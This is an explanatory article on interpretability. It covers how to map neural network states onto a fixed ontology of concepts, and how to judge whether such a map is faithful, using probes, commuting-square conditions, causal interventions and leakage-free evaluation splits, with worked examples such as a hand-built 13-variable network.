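# Mapping neural network states onto a fixed set of symbolic concepts, and judging whether the map is faithful

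## Network states, concepts and the map between them

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small calculations, and training on examples sets the details of those calculations. Researchers would like to describe what happens inside a network in ordinary concepts, such as that a picture contains a wheel or that two words mean the same thing. The numbers inside the network aren't labeled with these concepts, so researchers build a map, which is a rule that takes those numbers and returns a concept from a list fixed in advance. Building a map is fairly easy, but finding out whether its concepts are true of what the network represents and does is much harder.

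Philosophers have asked since at least the 1960s what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a given computation. An early answer was that some mapping should exist from the system's states to the computation's states, but this met the objection that such mappings are too easy to find (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). Artificial networks make the question practical, because anyone with the weights can record and change every number in the network.

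### Units, layers and directions

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron, which holds one number at a time. To compute it, the unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function to the sum. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer receives its numbers from the layer before. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the numbers in the units change with every input. The network's *state* at a layer, also called its activation, consists of the numbers that layer's units hold while the network processes one input.

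A state of 1,000 units is a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A *direction* in that space assigns a fixed weight to each unit, and the weighted sum of the units gives one number for each state. A *subspace* is the space spanned by several directions, such as the plane spanned by two.

Directions matter because a single unit often does not represent a concept by itself. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling, Zur and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two units store two yes-or-no facts on axes tilted by 20 degrees. If only the first fact is true, the units hold 0.94 and −0.34. If only the second is true, they hold 0.34 and 0.94. Both units change whenever either fact changes, so neither stands for one fact. The first fact instead has its own direction, since 0.94 times the first unit minus 0.34 times the second gives 1 when that fact is true and 0 when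 it is false, regardless of the second fact.

Much research on language models assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts generally lie along directions or in flat subspaces. The hypothesis has held up well in large language models, but Geiger and colleagues cite exceptions in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, where a vector's direction stores which symbol occurred and its size stores the symbol's position.

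### What an ontology contains

An ontology is a list of concepts with stated relations among them. An is-a link places one concept under another, as dog is placed under animal. An exclusion says that nothing can fall under both of two concepts, such as cat and dog. An ontology may also have relations between things, such as *has* between a train and its wagons, and it can define new concepts from existing ones.

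De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, wrote an ontology for simple drawings of trains. A passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle inside. A freight wagon contains shapes that are not circles, and a freight train has at least two freight wagons. A long freight train is both a long train and a freight train. A "Type B" train is either a passenger train or a long freight train.

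All of these statements hold for every train. Logicians distinguish such general statements from facts about one case, such as "the train in this picture is long". In description logics, the formal languages in which people usually write ontologies, the general statements form the TBox and the facts about individuals form the ABox. A map takes the state that one input produces and returns facts about that input, while the general statements come from whoever wrote the ontology. The network's states may not obey those general statements, so this has to be tested.

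### What people want from a map

Some people use the map only to check whether a state contains certain information, such as that the train is long. Others use it to explain an output by naming the concepts that led to it. A safety reviewer may want to check that a network follows a rule, for instance that a certain concept never influences a certain decision. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) adds the possibility of repair, in which a symbolic reasoning program finds a faulty concept inside a network and changes it.

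Reading concepts off a network's states requires only that the states contain the information, while explaining or repairing the network also requires that the network use that information in the way the map implies. Many disappointments in this field come from building a map for reading off concepts and then relying on it for explanation or repair.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Geiger and colleagues describe a network of 13 variables that is simple enough to follow on paper. It has four inputs, X1 to X4, each 0 or 1, and determines whether the pairs (X1, X2) and (X3, X4) are alike, meaning that both contain equal values or both contain different ones. The correct answer is "yes" for 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs contain equal values, and for 1, 0, 0, 1, where both contain different values. It is "no" for 1, 0, 1, 1, where only the second pair contains equal values.

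The network has two hidden layers of four units each, H1 to H4 and K1 to K4. In these formulas, the number in front of each variable is its weight, and any variable missing from a formula has weight zero.

| Layer | Calculation |
|---|---|
| First hidden layer | H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2); H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1); H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4); H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3) |
| Second hidden layer | K1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4); K2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2); K3 = ReLU(H1 + H2); K4 = ReLU(H3 + H4) |
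| Output | Y = ReLU(K1 + K2 − 0.99 K3 − 0.99 K4) |

An output of zero or less means "yes", and anything above zero means "no".

Take the input 1, 0, 0, 1. In the first hidden layer, H1 is 1 − 0 = 1. H2 would be −1, which ReLU turns into 0. H3 likewise comes to 0, and H4 to 1. In the second hidden layer K1 is 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 and K2 is also 0, while K3 and K4 are both 1. The sum at the output is 0 + 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, ReLU turns that into 0, and the answer is "yes". The sixteen possible inputs fall into four cases:

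| Pair 1-2 | Pair 3-4 | K1, K2, K3, K4 | Sum before the last ReLU | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | same | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| same | different | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

The paper circulates with +0.99 for the last two weights, but they should be −0.99. With plus signs, the last row would give 1.98 and a wrong "no". The larger network from which this one derives confirms the minus signs. Its formula in *Causal Abstraction* subtracts almost the whole of each pair's difference, and Geiger's code in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* sets the matching weights to −0.999999.

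The symbolic description of this network is a circuit with two intermediate variables. B1 is true when pair 1-2 is "same", B2 is true when pair 3-4 is "same", and the answer C is "yes" when B1 and B2 agree. The map from network to circuit sets B1 to true when H1 equals H2, B2 to true when H3 equals H4, and C to "yes" when Y is at most zero. The four K units correspond to nothing in the circuit.

Geiger and his co-authors chose these weights by hand so that the map would exist. Trained networks are seldom this easy to map. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network that learned the same kind of task from examples, researchers could not match B1 and B2 to groups of units. They first had to rotate the coordinates of a hidden layer, as in the example of the tilted axes.

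### What an accurate probe leaves open

The obvious way to get a map for a network that nobody designed is to train the map. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from network states. The researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the states at some layer and trains the probe to predict the labels from those states. If the probe then predicts the concept well on new inputs, the states must contain information about the concept.

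The train drawings are an early case of this with a full ontology. They are now mainly of historical interest, but the argument has changed little since. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three image networks, one for each of three types of train, using only the train type as a label. Each reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers then trained "mapping networks", one per concept, to read 11 of the ontology's concepts from the image networks' later layers. Each mapping network had either a single unit or three layers of 10, 5 and 1 units, and 800 labelled images were enough to train it. For the four relevant concepts read most accurately from each image network, accuracy ranged from about 94% to above 99%.

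Several findings support taking such results seriously. Concepts that mattered to a network's task were usually easier to extract than concepts that did not, and "has an open-roof car", which was irrelevant to all three networks' tasks, could not be extracted from any of them. Mapping networks also typically beat image classifiers trained from scratch on the same few labels, which suggests that the image networks had already done some of the processing needed to identify the concepts. The relevant information was sometimes concentrated in very few numbers. When the researchers cut the mapping network's inputs for the concept "war train" from 10,480 numbers to 4, its accuracy rose from 97% to 99%.

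Still, a probe can compute a concept that the network has not computed. In the 13-variable network, this can happen if someone trains a probe for "pair 1-2 is the same" on the four raw inputs, before the network has computed anything. A linear probe, which can only compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, gets at most 12 of the 16 cases right. A probe with two hidden units can get all 16 by learning to compute H1 and H2, but its perfect score would reflect the probe's computation rather than the network's. On the first hidden layer, a linear probe can also get all 16 right, because H1 + H2 is 0 for "same" and 1 for "different".

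This is the main reason to prefer linear probes. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite instead used nonlinear mapping networks, arguing that linear combinations are in general too weak to extract the concepts of an ontology. They may well be right, but a high score from a nonlinear map is weaker evidence that the original network encodes the concept. The failure on open-roof cars is some reassurance that their mapping networks were not finding everything unaided, and stricter controls are part of building the map.

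The other problem, which even an ideal probe would not solve, is that a network's state can contain information the network doesn't use. Unit K3 in the small network is 1 exactly when pair 1-2 is "different", so a probe that reads K3 alone is right every time. Yet if K3 is held at zero for every input, all sixteen answers stay the same. K3 and K4 matter in the larger network, where two pairs can differ by unequal amounts, but they are redundant when the inputs are only 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues warn that a probe trained separately from the network may pick up a mere correlation between states and concept.

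The trains are a less artificial example. The mapping network could read "long train" from the type C network, although length was irrelevant to the definition of type C. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attributed this to bias in the data, since most type C trains happened to be long. Accuracy does not show whether the type C network relied on length to reach its answers or length merely left a trace in its states. The study's test of meaning does not settle this either. The researchers covered parts of an image with a grey square and watched the mapping network's output, and they could make sense of the result in 94% of images. But this test shows which parts of an image the mapping network responds to, not what the image network does with the concept.

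Geiger and colleagues, following criteria that Harding summarised in 2023, set three conditions for part of a state to represent a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition.

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tested whether image models use the concepts that probes find in their states. They had five models label synthetic pictures, where each of 18 labels stood for a combination of a layout, a shape and a stroke. Linear probes found the component concepts, even in combinations that the probes had not seen in training. If the models used these concepts to choose labels, deleting one from the state should have reduced accuracy to chance on the labels that depend on it, without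 affecting the others. The models failed these tests. The failure is not conclusive, because the deletion method removed only the most prominent direction for each concept, and the models may have kept the same information in other directions. Lovering and Pavlick left the causal question open and called for better tools. Swap tests, which copy part of a state from one run into another, are one such tool.

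### Faithful and merely plausible

A description is plausible if it makes sense to someone who knows the subject, and *faithful* if it is true of what the network represents and does within a stated range of inputs. *Causal Abstraction*, drawing on Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) among others, informally defines faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation matches the real reasoning behind a model's behaviour.

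The train study shows how easily a plausible justification can be mistaken for a faithful one. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite fed the concepts they had extracted to a logical reasoner, which produced justifications such as that a train is of type B because it is long and a freight train, and long freight trains are of type B. For 86% to 94% of the images, depending on the network, every justification was correct, meaning that the concepts in it were true of the picture. A correct justification could still describe reasoning that the network never used. They acknowledged that their justifications were "not necessarily a representation of how neural networks really reach their outputs".

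Matching outputs do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that gives the same answers as the one with B1 and B2. It also has a variable that is true when pair 1-2 is "same", but no other part of the circuit uses that variable. Another variable computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. The explanation "It compares each pair, then compares the results" is plausible for both circuits but, taken literally, is faithful only to the first. A method that uses only inputs and outputs has to give both circuits the same explanation. *Causal Abstraction* makes this criticism of LIME, a popular technique that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input.

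Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, a point *Causal Abstraction* credits to Jacovi and Goldberg. A map may hold for nine inputs in ten, or for short sentences but not long ones. How many exceptions are acceptable depends on the use. Someone may need a map with none on inputs where a mistake would be dangerous, while a rough map will do elsewhere. Anyone who claims that a map is faithful therefore has to specify which inputs the claim covers and how faithfulness was measured.

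## Choosing which structure the map must preserve

Anyone who claims that a map is faithful also has to say which relations among the concepts should hold among the network's states. No useful map keeps every relation, because its purpose is to leave out detail. The choice of which relations to keep determines which failures later tests can reveal.

### Homomorphisms, embeddings and isomorphisms

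The concepts cat, dog and animal have two "is a" links, since every cat is an animal and every dog is an animal. A *homomorphism* is a map that preserves every existing relation. If ≤ represents "is a", then sending cat to 1, dog to 2 and animal to 3 is a homomorphism, because 1 ≤ 3 and 2 ≤ 3. But this map also adds a false relation, because 1 ≤ 2 would mean that every cat is a dog. Sending all three concepts to 3 is also a homomorphism, but it loses every distinction between them.

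An *embedding* sends different concepts to different places and adds no relations. If set inclusion represents "is a", sending cat to {1}, dog to {2} and animal to {1, 2, 3} is an embedding, since neither {1} nor {2} contains the other. An *isomorphism* is an embedding that also covers every element of the target. If the target consists of just those three sets, the same map is an isomorphism, and so is the map with cat and dog swapped. The is-a relations don't distinguish cat from dog, so a test of structure alone can't show that a map assigns those labels correctly.

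In a network, the natural target is a set of regions, one for each concept. The region R(C) contains all the states at a layer that the map assigns to concept C. In the table below, s(x) is the state on input x, c(C) is the average state for concept C, and m(s) is the map's output for state s. T is the network's step from one state to the next, and t is the matching symbolic step. A change someone makes to the state is i, and the matching change to the concepts is i*.

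| Structure | Condition | Rules out | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | s(x) ∈ R(C) exactly when x is a C | Inputs the map misreads | Whether the network uses the concept |
| Is-a order | R(C) ⊆ R(D) exactly when every C is a D | States that count as dog but not as animal | Swapped labels |
| Logical consequence | α holds of the regions exactly when the ontology entails α, for general statements α | States that count as both cat and dog | Wrong facts about single inputs |
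| Distances | dist(c(C), c(D)) < dist(c(C), c(E)) whenever C is closer to D than to E in the ontology | Cats that lie nearer to trucks than to dogs | Whether the network uses those distances |
| Steps of computation | m(T(s)) = t(m(s)) | Concepts whose next value depends on something the map leaves out | Concepts that the network carries along without using |
| Effects of interventions | m(T(i(s))) = t(i*(m(s))) | Concepts that make no difference to the output | Effects of interventions nobody has tried |

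### Membership, order and logical consequence

An ordinary probe tests membership. Preserving the is-a order also requires that one concept's region lie inside another's exactly when the first concept is a kind of the second. If the map only had to preserve every is-a link, it could pass by assigning the whole state space to every concept. The survey *Ontology Embedding* (2024) describes a method, CatE, that avoids this. It translates an ontology one-to-one into a lattice, an ordered structure of concepts, and then places the concepts in a vector space in a way that preserves the lattice.

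Logical consequence goes further because rules combine. In the train ontology, a long freight train is a freight train, and a freight train has at least two freight wagons. Long freight trains therefore have at least two freight wagons, although nobody wrote that rule down. Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Base Embeddings*, separate three properties that a set of regions can have:

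- *Entailment closure*: everything that follows from the ontology holds of the regions.
- *Strong faithfulness*: only what follows from the ontology holds of the regions.
- *Weak faithfulness*: nothing that holds of the regions contradicts the ontology.

Closure and strong faithfulness together give the "exactly when" in the table. Bourgaux and colleagues recommend strong faithfulness for general statements but only weak faithfulness for facts about individuals. Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães (2023) take a similar view in *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings*. Weak faithfulness for individuals suits a map of network states because the map is meant to supply facts that no ontology entails, such as that a particular picture shows a dog.

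A candidate statement can follow from the ontology, contradict it or be left open by it. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (Mashkova and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses this division to grade models that score candidate statements. At the lowest of its four levels, a model must score statements that follow above contradictory ones. At the second, it must not score any contradictory statement above a consistent one. At the third, it must score all open statements strictly between the other two kinds. At the fourth, it must also rank the open statements by the share of possible worlds in which they hold.

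None of the seven models tested met all four levels. On a small ontology about pizza, the model TransE was best at scoring statements that follow from the ontology higher than the alternatives. But in 61% of pairs, it scored a statement the ontology leaves open no higher than one that contradicts the ontology, where guessing would give about 50%. These models learn their vectors from an ontology rather than from a trained network's states, so the figures don't carry over to network maps. But for network maps too, good ranking scores are little evidence that the map can separate an unlikely combination from an impossible one.

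Geometry also limits which rules a map can keep. A region is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear probe's region is convex because it contains everything on one side of a flat boundary. For the pair (X1, X2) in the 13-variable network, the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 are "different", while 0, 0 and 1, 1 are "same". Both pairs of inputs have the midpoint 0.5, 0.5, so convex regions for "same" and "different" must overlap there, which breaks the rule that nothing is both. Bourgaux and colleagues give the general form of this argument, which explains why a linear probe on the raw inputs failed. The first hidden layer removes the obstacle by sending both "same" inputs to a single point.

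The number of dimensions also limits which overlaps between concepts convex regions can represent. Suppose any three of four concepts can apply to the same thing, but all four never do. Four convex regions in a plane cannot represent this, and in *d* dimensions the same problem can arise with as few as *d* + 2 concepts. A layer with thousands of units has plenty of dimensions, but a map that reads many concepts from a small subspace may have too few.

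In 2024 Bourgaux and colleagues found no implemented method with the faithfulness properties they had defined. *BoxLitE* (2026) gives an algorithm that builds faithful box-shaped regions for any consistent ontology in one restricted language. This proves that such regions can exist, but it does not show that a network trained on something else contains them.

### Why distances are a risky choice

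Distances give a picture of how a network arranges its concepts, but they depend on coordinates that the network's behaviour doesn't fix. In the 13-variable network, multiplying the weights into H1 by 10 and dividing the weights out of H1 by 10 leaves every answer the same. Before the change, both kinds of "different" pair are at distance 1 from "same". Afterwards, one is at distance 10 and the other is still at 1.

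This problem also arises in a more general setting in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026). The smallest linear model of a process is unique only up to an invertible change of coordinates, so measuring error in it also requires choosing how to measure length.

A map can also score well on geometry without preserving the network's behaviour. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, looked for operations on an image network's features that match a change of hue in the picture. A random rotation of the feature space could beat a correctly fitted operation on one geometric score, even though the rotation destroyed the network's later behaviour. Distances suit similarity searches and comparisons with human similarity judgments, provided the researcher fixes the measure before looking at the results.

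### The commuting square

For steps of computation, the standard condition is a commutative square: running a step of the network and then mapping the result to concepts must give the same result as mapping to concepts first and then running the corresponding step on them. Erik Jenner's *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* uses this condition to describe what makes a set of concepts good for prediction.

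```
network state  ---- T ---->  next network state
      |                              |
      m                              m
      v                              v
  concepts     ---- t ---->    next concepts
```

Two routes lead from the top left corner of the square to the bottom right. One runs the network for a step, T, and then translates the result with the map m. The other translates first and then applies the symbolic rule t. The square *commutes* if both routes always give the same result, so that m(T(s)) = t(m(s)) for every state s. The network determines T and the researcher chooses m, which leaves the question of whether any rule t makes the square commute. Such a rule exists exactly when any two states that share a translation step to states that also share a translation.

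Jenner's urn shows how this can fail. It holds known numbers of red, green and blue balls, which someone draws one at a time without putting them back. Because the draws are random, the square compares probabilities. Counting the blue balls drawn so far works, as long as one also knows the total number of draws. If the urn started with five balls of each colour and two of the first five draws were blue, the next ball is blue with probability 3/10, regardless of how many of the other three were red or green.

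Tracking only the product of the blue and red counts doesn't work. After five draws, the product is 4 if the draws were four blue and one red, or if they were two blue, two red and one green. In the first case, the next product is 4, 5 or 8, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. In the second, it is 4 or 6, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. No rule based only on the current product can give both predictions, so anyone who needs the product has to track something more, such as both counts.

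The step can also be an arithmetic operation. Computers usually store a real number in floating-point form, as its leading digits and an exponent that gives its scale. Jenner asks why they shouldn't store, say, the 1,000th to 1,010th digits after the decimal point instead. This would nearly work for addition, because each digit of a sum depends on the digits in the same place, apart from carries. It fails for multiplication, because the 1,000th digit of a product depends on digits throughout both factors, such as the 10th of one and the 990th of the other. (Jenner pairs the 10th with the 100th, but those two contribute at about the 110th.) The leading digits of a product, however, depend almost entirely on the leading digits of the factors. The exponent is included because addition can't be done without the scale of each number. Requiring the map to preserve both operations therefore leads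 quite naturally to floating-point numbers, while requiring it to preserve only addition would allow a strange choice of digits.

In *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, Jenner shows that the same square covers labels, relations and random steps, and that for groups it gives the ordinary group homomorphism. In a network, the maps on the left and right of the square will usually differ, since each layer has its own. Several layers may also correspond to a single symbolic step, which Jenner's basic version doesn't allow.

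### Why an empty ontology passes

An ontology with no concepts makes every such square commute, because it gives every state the same blank description and so always predicts the next description correctly. A complete copy of the network also makes every square commute. Jenner's 2023 *Research agenda* therefore adds two requirements: the concepts must help to predict something of interest, and there should be as few of them as possible. Jenner later found that a unique smallest choice of concepts exists when the squares must commute exactly, but that condition is so strict that the smallest choice may often be the whole computation.

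Someone who starts from an ontology would therefore choose the concepts of interest first, then check that the square commutes, and then add any further variables needed to make it commute. Dropping the concepts that prevent it from commuting can instead produce a perfect score simply because no concepts are left.

Even with the concepts fixed, a commuting square doesn't show that the network uses them. In the 13-variable network, we can read "pair 1-2 is the same" from H1 = H2 in the first hidden layer and from K3 = 0 in the second. The square then commutes on all sixteen inputs, with a symbolic step that copies the value. But K3 is redundant on these inputs. Suppose we take an input where only pair 1-2 is "different", so the answer is "no", and set K3 to zero. According to the map, both pairs are now "same" and the answer should become "yes", but the network still returns "no". Only the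 last condition in the table, which adds interventions to the same square, detects this. That condition is the basis of causal abstraction and of the swap tests later on.

### Wentworth's stricter condition

John Wentworth asks for more than Jenner does. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he requires a summary f(X) of some variables X to keep all the information in X about variables far away, so that P(far | f(X)) = P(far | X). For example, an astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because at that distance only a star's total mass and centre of mass matter.

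Jenner redraws this as a square whose right-hand arrow points upwards. The next state of the world must now be predictable from the concepts, whereas Jenner's own condition requires only that the next concepts be predictable. Whatever passes the stricter test also passes Jenner's, since one can predict the world and then translate the prediction into concepts. The empty ontology fails the stricter test, so nobody has to specify an interest first. But over a short distance, the concepts may have to capture nearly every detail of the world's state. The test becomes practical where noise wipes out most of that detail along the way.

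*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the current form of the idea, using a hidden variable Λ and two observations, X1 and X2. *Mediation* means that X1 and X2 are independent once Λ is known. *Redundancy* means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated portions of the gas. Either portion is enough to work out the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about those of the other.

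Suppose a second model makes the same predictions about X1 and X2, and its hidden variable also mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λ is then guaranteed to be a function of that variable if and only if Λ meets both conditions. Redundancy is necessary because the second model might use X1 or X2 as its hidden variable, and Λ would have to be recoverable from either. The theorem is also robust to small errors in the conditions.

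This could tell a researcher which concepts to expect in a network whose predictions match a human model of the same data. But a fixed ontology usually contains concepts that somebody found convenient, such as the "Type B" train, and these may not be natural in this sense. Jenner's weaker square is the more usable test for such concepts.

### How much error to allow

Trained networks rarely satisfy any of these conditions exactly, and a small error per step can have very different effects over a long run. Cifuentes analyzes this for transducers, which are machines with hidden states that receive an input and produce an output at each step, possibly at random. An ε-homomorphism maps the states, inputs and outputs of one transducer to those of a simpler one. From every state and input, the translated probability of any event involving the next state and output must be within ε of its probability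 in the simpler transducer. The starting probabilities must also agree to within ε.

These errors add up when maps are chained. If a map from a network to a detailed symbolic model has error 0.02, and a map from that model to a simpler one has error 0.03, the combined map has error at most 0.05.

Small one-step errors can add up over long runs. Suppose the real machine produces an error symbol with probability 0.01 at every step and the symbolic model never does. About 63% of 100-step runs will then contain an error, as will more than 99% of 500-step runs. Cifuentes proves that no bound on the one-step error can prevent this in general. But if the two machines keep the same inputs and outputs, and each step has γ times the weight of the one before, with γ less than 1, the total difference in behaviour is at most ε/(1 − γ)². With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1, out of a maximum of 9.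 A map that is accurate for one layer at a time therefore needs a separate test over the full length of computation it is supposed to describe.

The choice of model also matters. Cifuentes shows that for some behaviours, the ordinary transducers that produce them have no common simplification, even if one allows any error short of the maximum. But when two suitably simple processes behave almost alike, the smallest linear model of one maps onto the smallest linear model of the other with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. That trained networks contain such linear models is still a conjecture, and Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found one. Experiments have found some evidence for predictive transducers, a different type of model whose hidden states hold no information about the future beyond what past inputs and outputs already give.

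Sun's work on changes of hue is closer to real networks. Write ψ(x) for a layer's features on input x, and τ for a change to the input, such as turning a red object blue. An operation on the features can match τ exactly when

ψ(x) = ψ(y) implies ψ(τx) = ψ(τy).

If the network gives two inputs the same features, it must also give them the same features after the change τ is applied to both. This is the condition for completing Jenner's square with τ as the step. Constant features satisfy it trivially, so Sun also asks which changes can still be distinguished using the features.

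Being able to read a concept from the features doesn't guarantee that an operation on them can match a change to the input. If an input consists of two numbers, u and v, and the features keep only u, a probe can read u perfectly. But no operation on the features can match a change that swaps u and v, because the features don't contain v. Discarding information causes a problem only when the change moves discarded information into the part of the input that the features keep.

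Sun tested the condition on four pretrained image networks, using pairs of inputs that the later part of a network treated as nearly equal. Sun set the threshold for near equality so that 1% of random pairs would meet it. After a change of hue, 25% to 46% of the pairs still met the threshold, and after a heat-like blurring, 58% to 82% did. The condition holds far more often than expected by chance, but with many exceptions.

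For linear networks, Sun derives the error of the best linear operation as κ/√(1 + κ²). Here κ is the amount of discarded information that the change brings back, divided by the size of the change within the kept part. In a controlled setting, the formula was accurate to within 0.01. At 42 places in real networks, it predicted success scores that were 0.40 to 0.65 too high, so it can't replace measuring the error in the network being studied.

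### From purpose to structure

A map should preserve the relations its use depends on, and failing to preserve other relations is no reason to reject it. Almost every map should preserve membership, because the other conditions can't determine the labels.

| Purpose | Structure to demand |
|---|---|
| Reading one concept off a state | Membership |
| Answering at several levels of detail, with "animal" where "dog" is uncertain | Membership and is-a order |
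| Passing concepts to a logical reasoner | Membership and logical consequence |
| Finding similar cases | Distances, with the measure fixed in advance |
| Predicting how a computation will continue | Membership and steps, tested over the full length of the run |
| Explaining an output, repairing a network or checking that a concept never influences a decision | Membership and effects of interventions |

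## Building a map without fitting it to the test

After choosing which structure to preserve, a researcher still has to build the map, and nearly every method involves adjusting something until the results look right. If the researcher makes those adjustments on the same examples, concepts or interventions that are later used to test the map, the map will pass the test regardless of what the network does.

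Testing a map on the examples used to build it is circular. A linear probe on a layer of 1,000 units can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 1,001 states, barring coincidences in their arrangement. If the labels come from coin tosses, the probe will score 100% on those states and about 50% on new ones.

Choosing concepts by their test results can also fit the map to the test. Suppose someone tries 100 concepts that a network does not encode, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. About five should pass, and dropping the other 95 leaves an ontology in which every concept passed. A map can be fitted to intervention tests too. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a map by training it to pass swap tests, so its score on those swaps is only a training score.

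### The order of work

The remedy is to do things in a fixed order:

1. Fix the concepts, their relations, the inputs that the claim will cover and the score that will count as a pass.
2. Choose the source of the map: the network's weights, labelled examples that will play no part in the test, or relations among the concepts alone.
3. Freeze the map, including the layer it reads, its thresholds and any preprocessing.
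4. Test it on material that had no influence on the first three steps. Anyone who changes the map after seeing the result needs new material for the next version.

Preparing labelled examples can take a lot of work. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) probes language models for four concepts, using datasets designed to keep out accidental clues to the labels. It uses prompted classifiers to relabel the examples, and checks each classifier against 360 to 600 examples labelled by hand. But one language model with one prompt generated all the training and test examples, so the paper warns that its test accuracy may be misleading.

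The second step needs only the weights in the 13-variable network. The formulas for H1 and H2 show that the two are equal only when X1 equals X2, so we can build the map without running the network and keep all sixteen inputs for the test. Trained networks are rarely this easy to read, and most maps come from labelled examples.

The preprocessing steps have to be frozen along with the probe. To detect false answers by language models, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) fitted every scaling step, projection and classifier on questions about scientists, then applied the whole pipeline unchanged to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Small preprocessing details can decide the outcome. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a pipeline inserted the start-of-text marker twice, and the probe on one model performed at chance. Fixing the error changed both the score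 and the choice of layer.

### What leaks through each split

Test examples can differ from the examples used to build the map and still share whatever the map relies on. There are four things to keep separate, and each split still allows a shortcut.

| Keep apart | Shortcut this blocks | Shortcut that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, with near-copies on the same side | Recalling a nearly identical state | Wording common to all the examples |
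| Sentence templates | Recognising the template | Cue words that any wording needs |
| Concepts | Remembering which concepts usually get a "yes" | Similar concepts on the other side |
| Relations | Remembering the links themselves | Links that follow from the training links |

The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* pairs each example that has a conflict between the text and the model's memory with a near-copy that has none. A random split by row often puts one member of a pair in training and the other, with the opposite label, in the test. With that split, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, well below chance, while a split that kept pairs together gave 0.56. Leaks usually raise a map's test accuracy, but this one lowered it, and the leaky scores would have been useless for choosing a layer.

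People's names can leak information too, since a probe may memorize which people a model tends to get wrong. *When the Wrong Key Wins* therefore keeps all the questions about each person on the same side of the split in its tests on scientists.

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a moral question appeals to a rule or to consequences. Most of the benchmark questions followed two templates, one opening with "Given the social rule that" and the other with "Considering the outcomes". The probe classified every benchmark test question correctly, but so did a classifier that only counted words. On 32 new questions that Shi wrote by hand, the accuracy of the word-counting classifiers fell to 50% and 44%, and that of the probe fell to 59%.

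The probe's 59% accuracy is 19 questions out of 32, and coin tossing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. Its lead over the word counters is therefore weak evidence for Shi's view that it detects something beyond the templates' wording. A hand-written list of keywords got 75%, since a question about rules has to include some indication that it is about rules. In the earlier test, which held out whole benchmarks, accuracy was 90% to 100% on three of the four sources and 52% on the fourth, where both kinds of question began with the same words.

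Researchers now often build this split in from the start. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) draws its sentences from a grid of 340 contexts, such as a profession placed in a sentence frame. No context appears in both training and test, and sentences that differ only in a word such as "man" or "woman" are always on the same side of the split.

*Concepts.* The best evidence here comes from older work on word vectors. A classifier receives the vectors of two words and predicts whether the first is a kind of the second. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) describes how such classifiers mostly learn whether the second word is a typical category, like "animal", and ignore the first. *HyperLex* (2016) reports that, as a result, trained models gave high scores even to the pair "plant, animal". When training and test shared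 no words, almost all the ordinary regression models failed to beat methods with no training.

Such a split discards every pair with one word on each side, which left only 28,295 of 70,679 word pairs in the first of these studies. *Instantiation* (2018) applies the same rule to individuals. If the pair "George Washington, President of the United States" is in the test set, it removes every training pair that contains either name. The examples used for tuning also need their own vocabulary, or tuning will favour the settings under which the model memorises best.

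Some leakage remains even after this. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) points out that one dataset has "device" in its training part and "appliance" in its test part. Because these words are similar and both are typical categories, a classifier may just learn the region of space where typical categories lie. For a network map, holding out a whole branch of the ontology, such as all vehicles, is safer than holding out scattered concepts.

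*Relations.* Suppose a map is trained on "every dog is a mammal" and "every mammal is an animal", then tested on whether it preserves "every dog is an animal". Any map that preserves the two training links also preserves the third. The researcher should therefore withhold enough links from training that the remaining ones do not entail those in the test. A logical reasoner can check this. The same applies to inverse relations, because "the train has this wagon" entails "this wagon is part of the train".

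### Control tasks and description length

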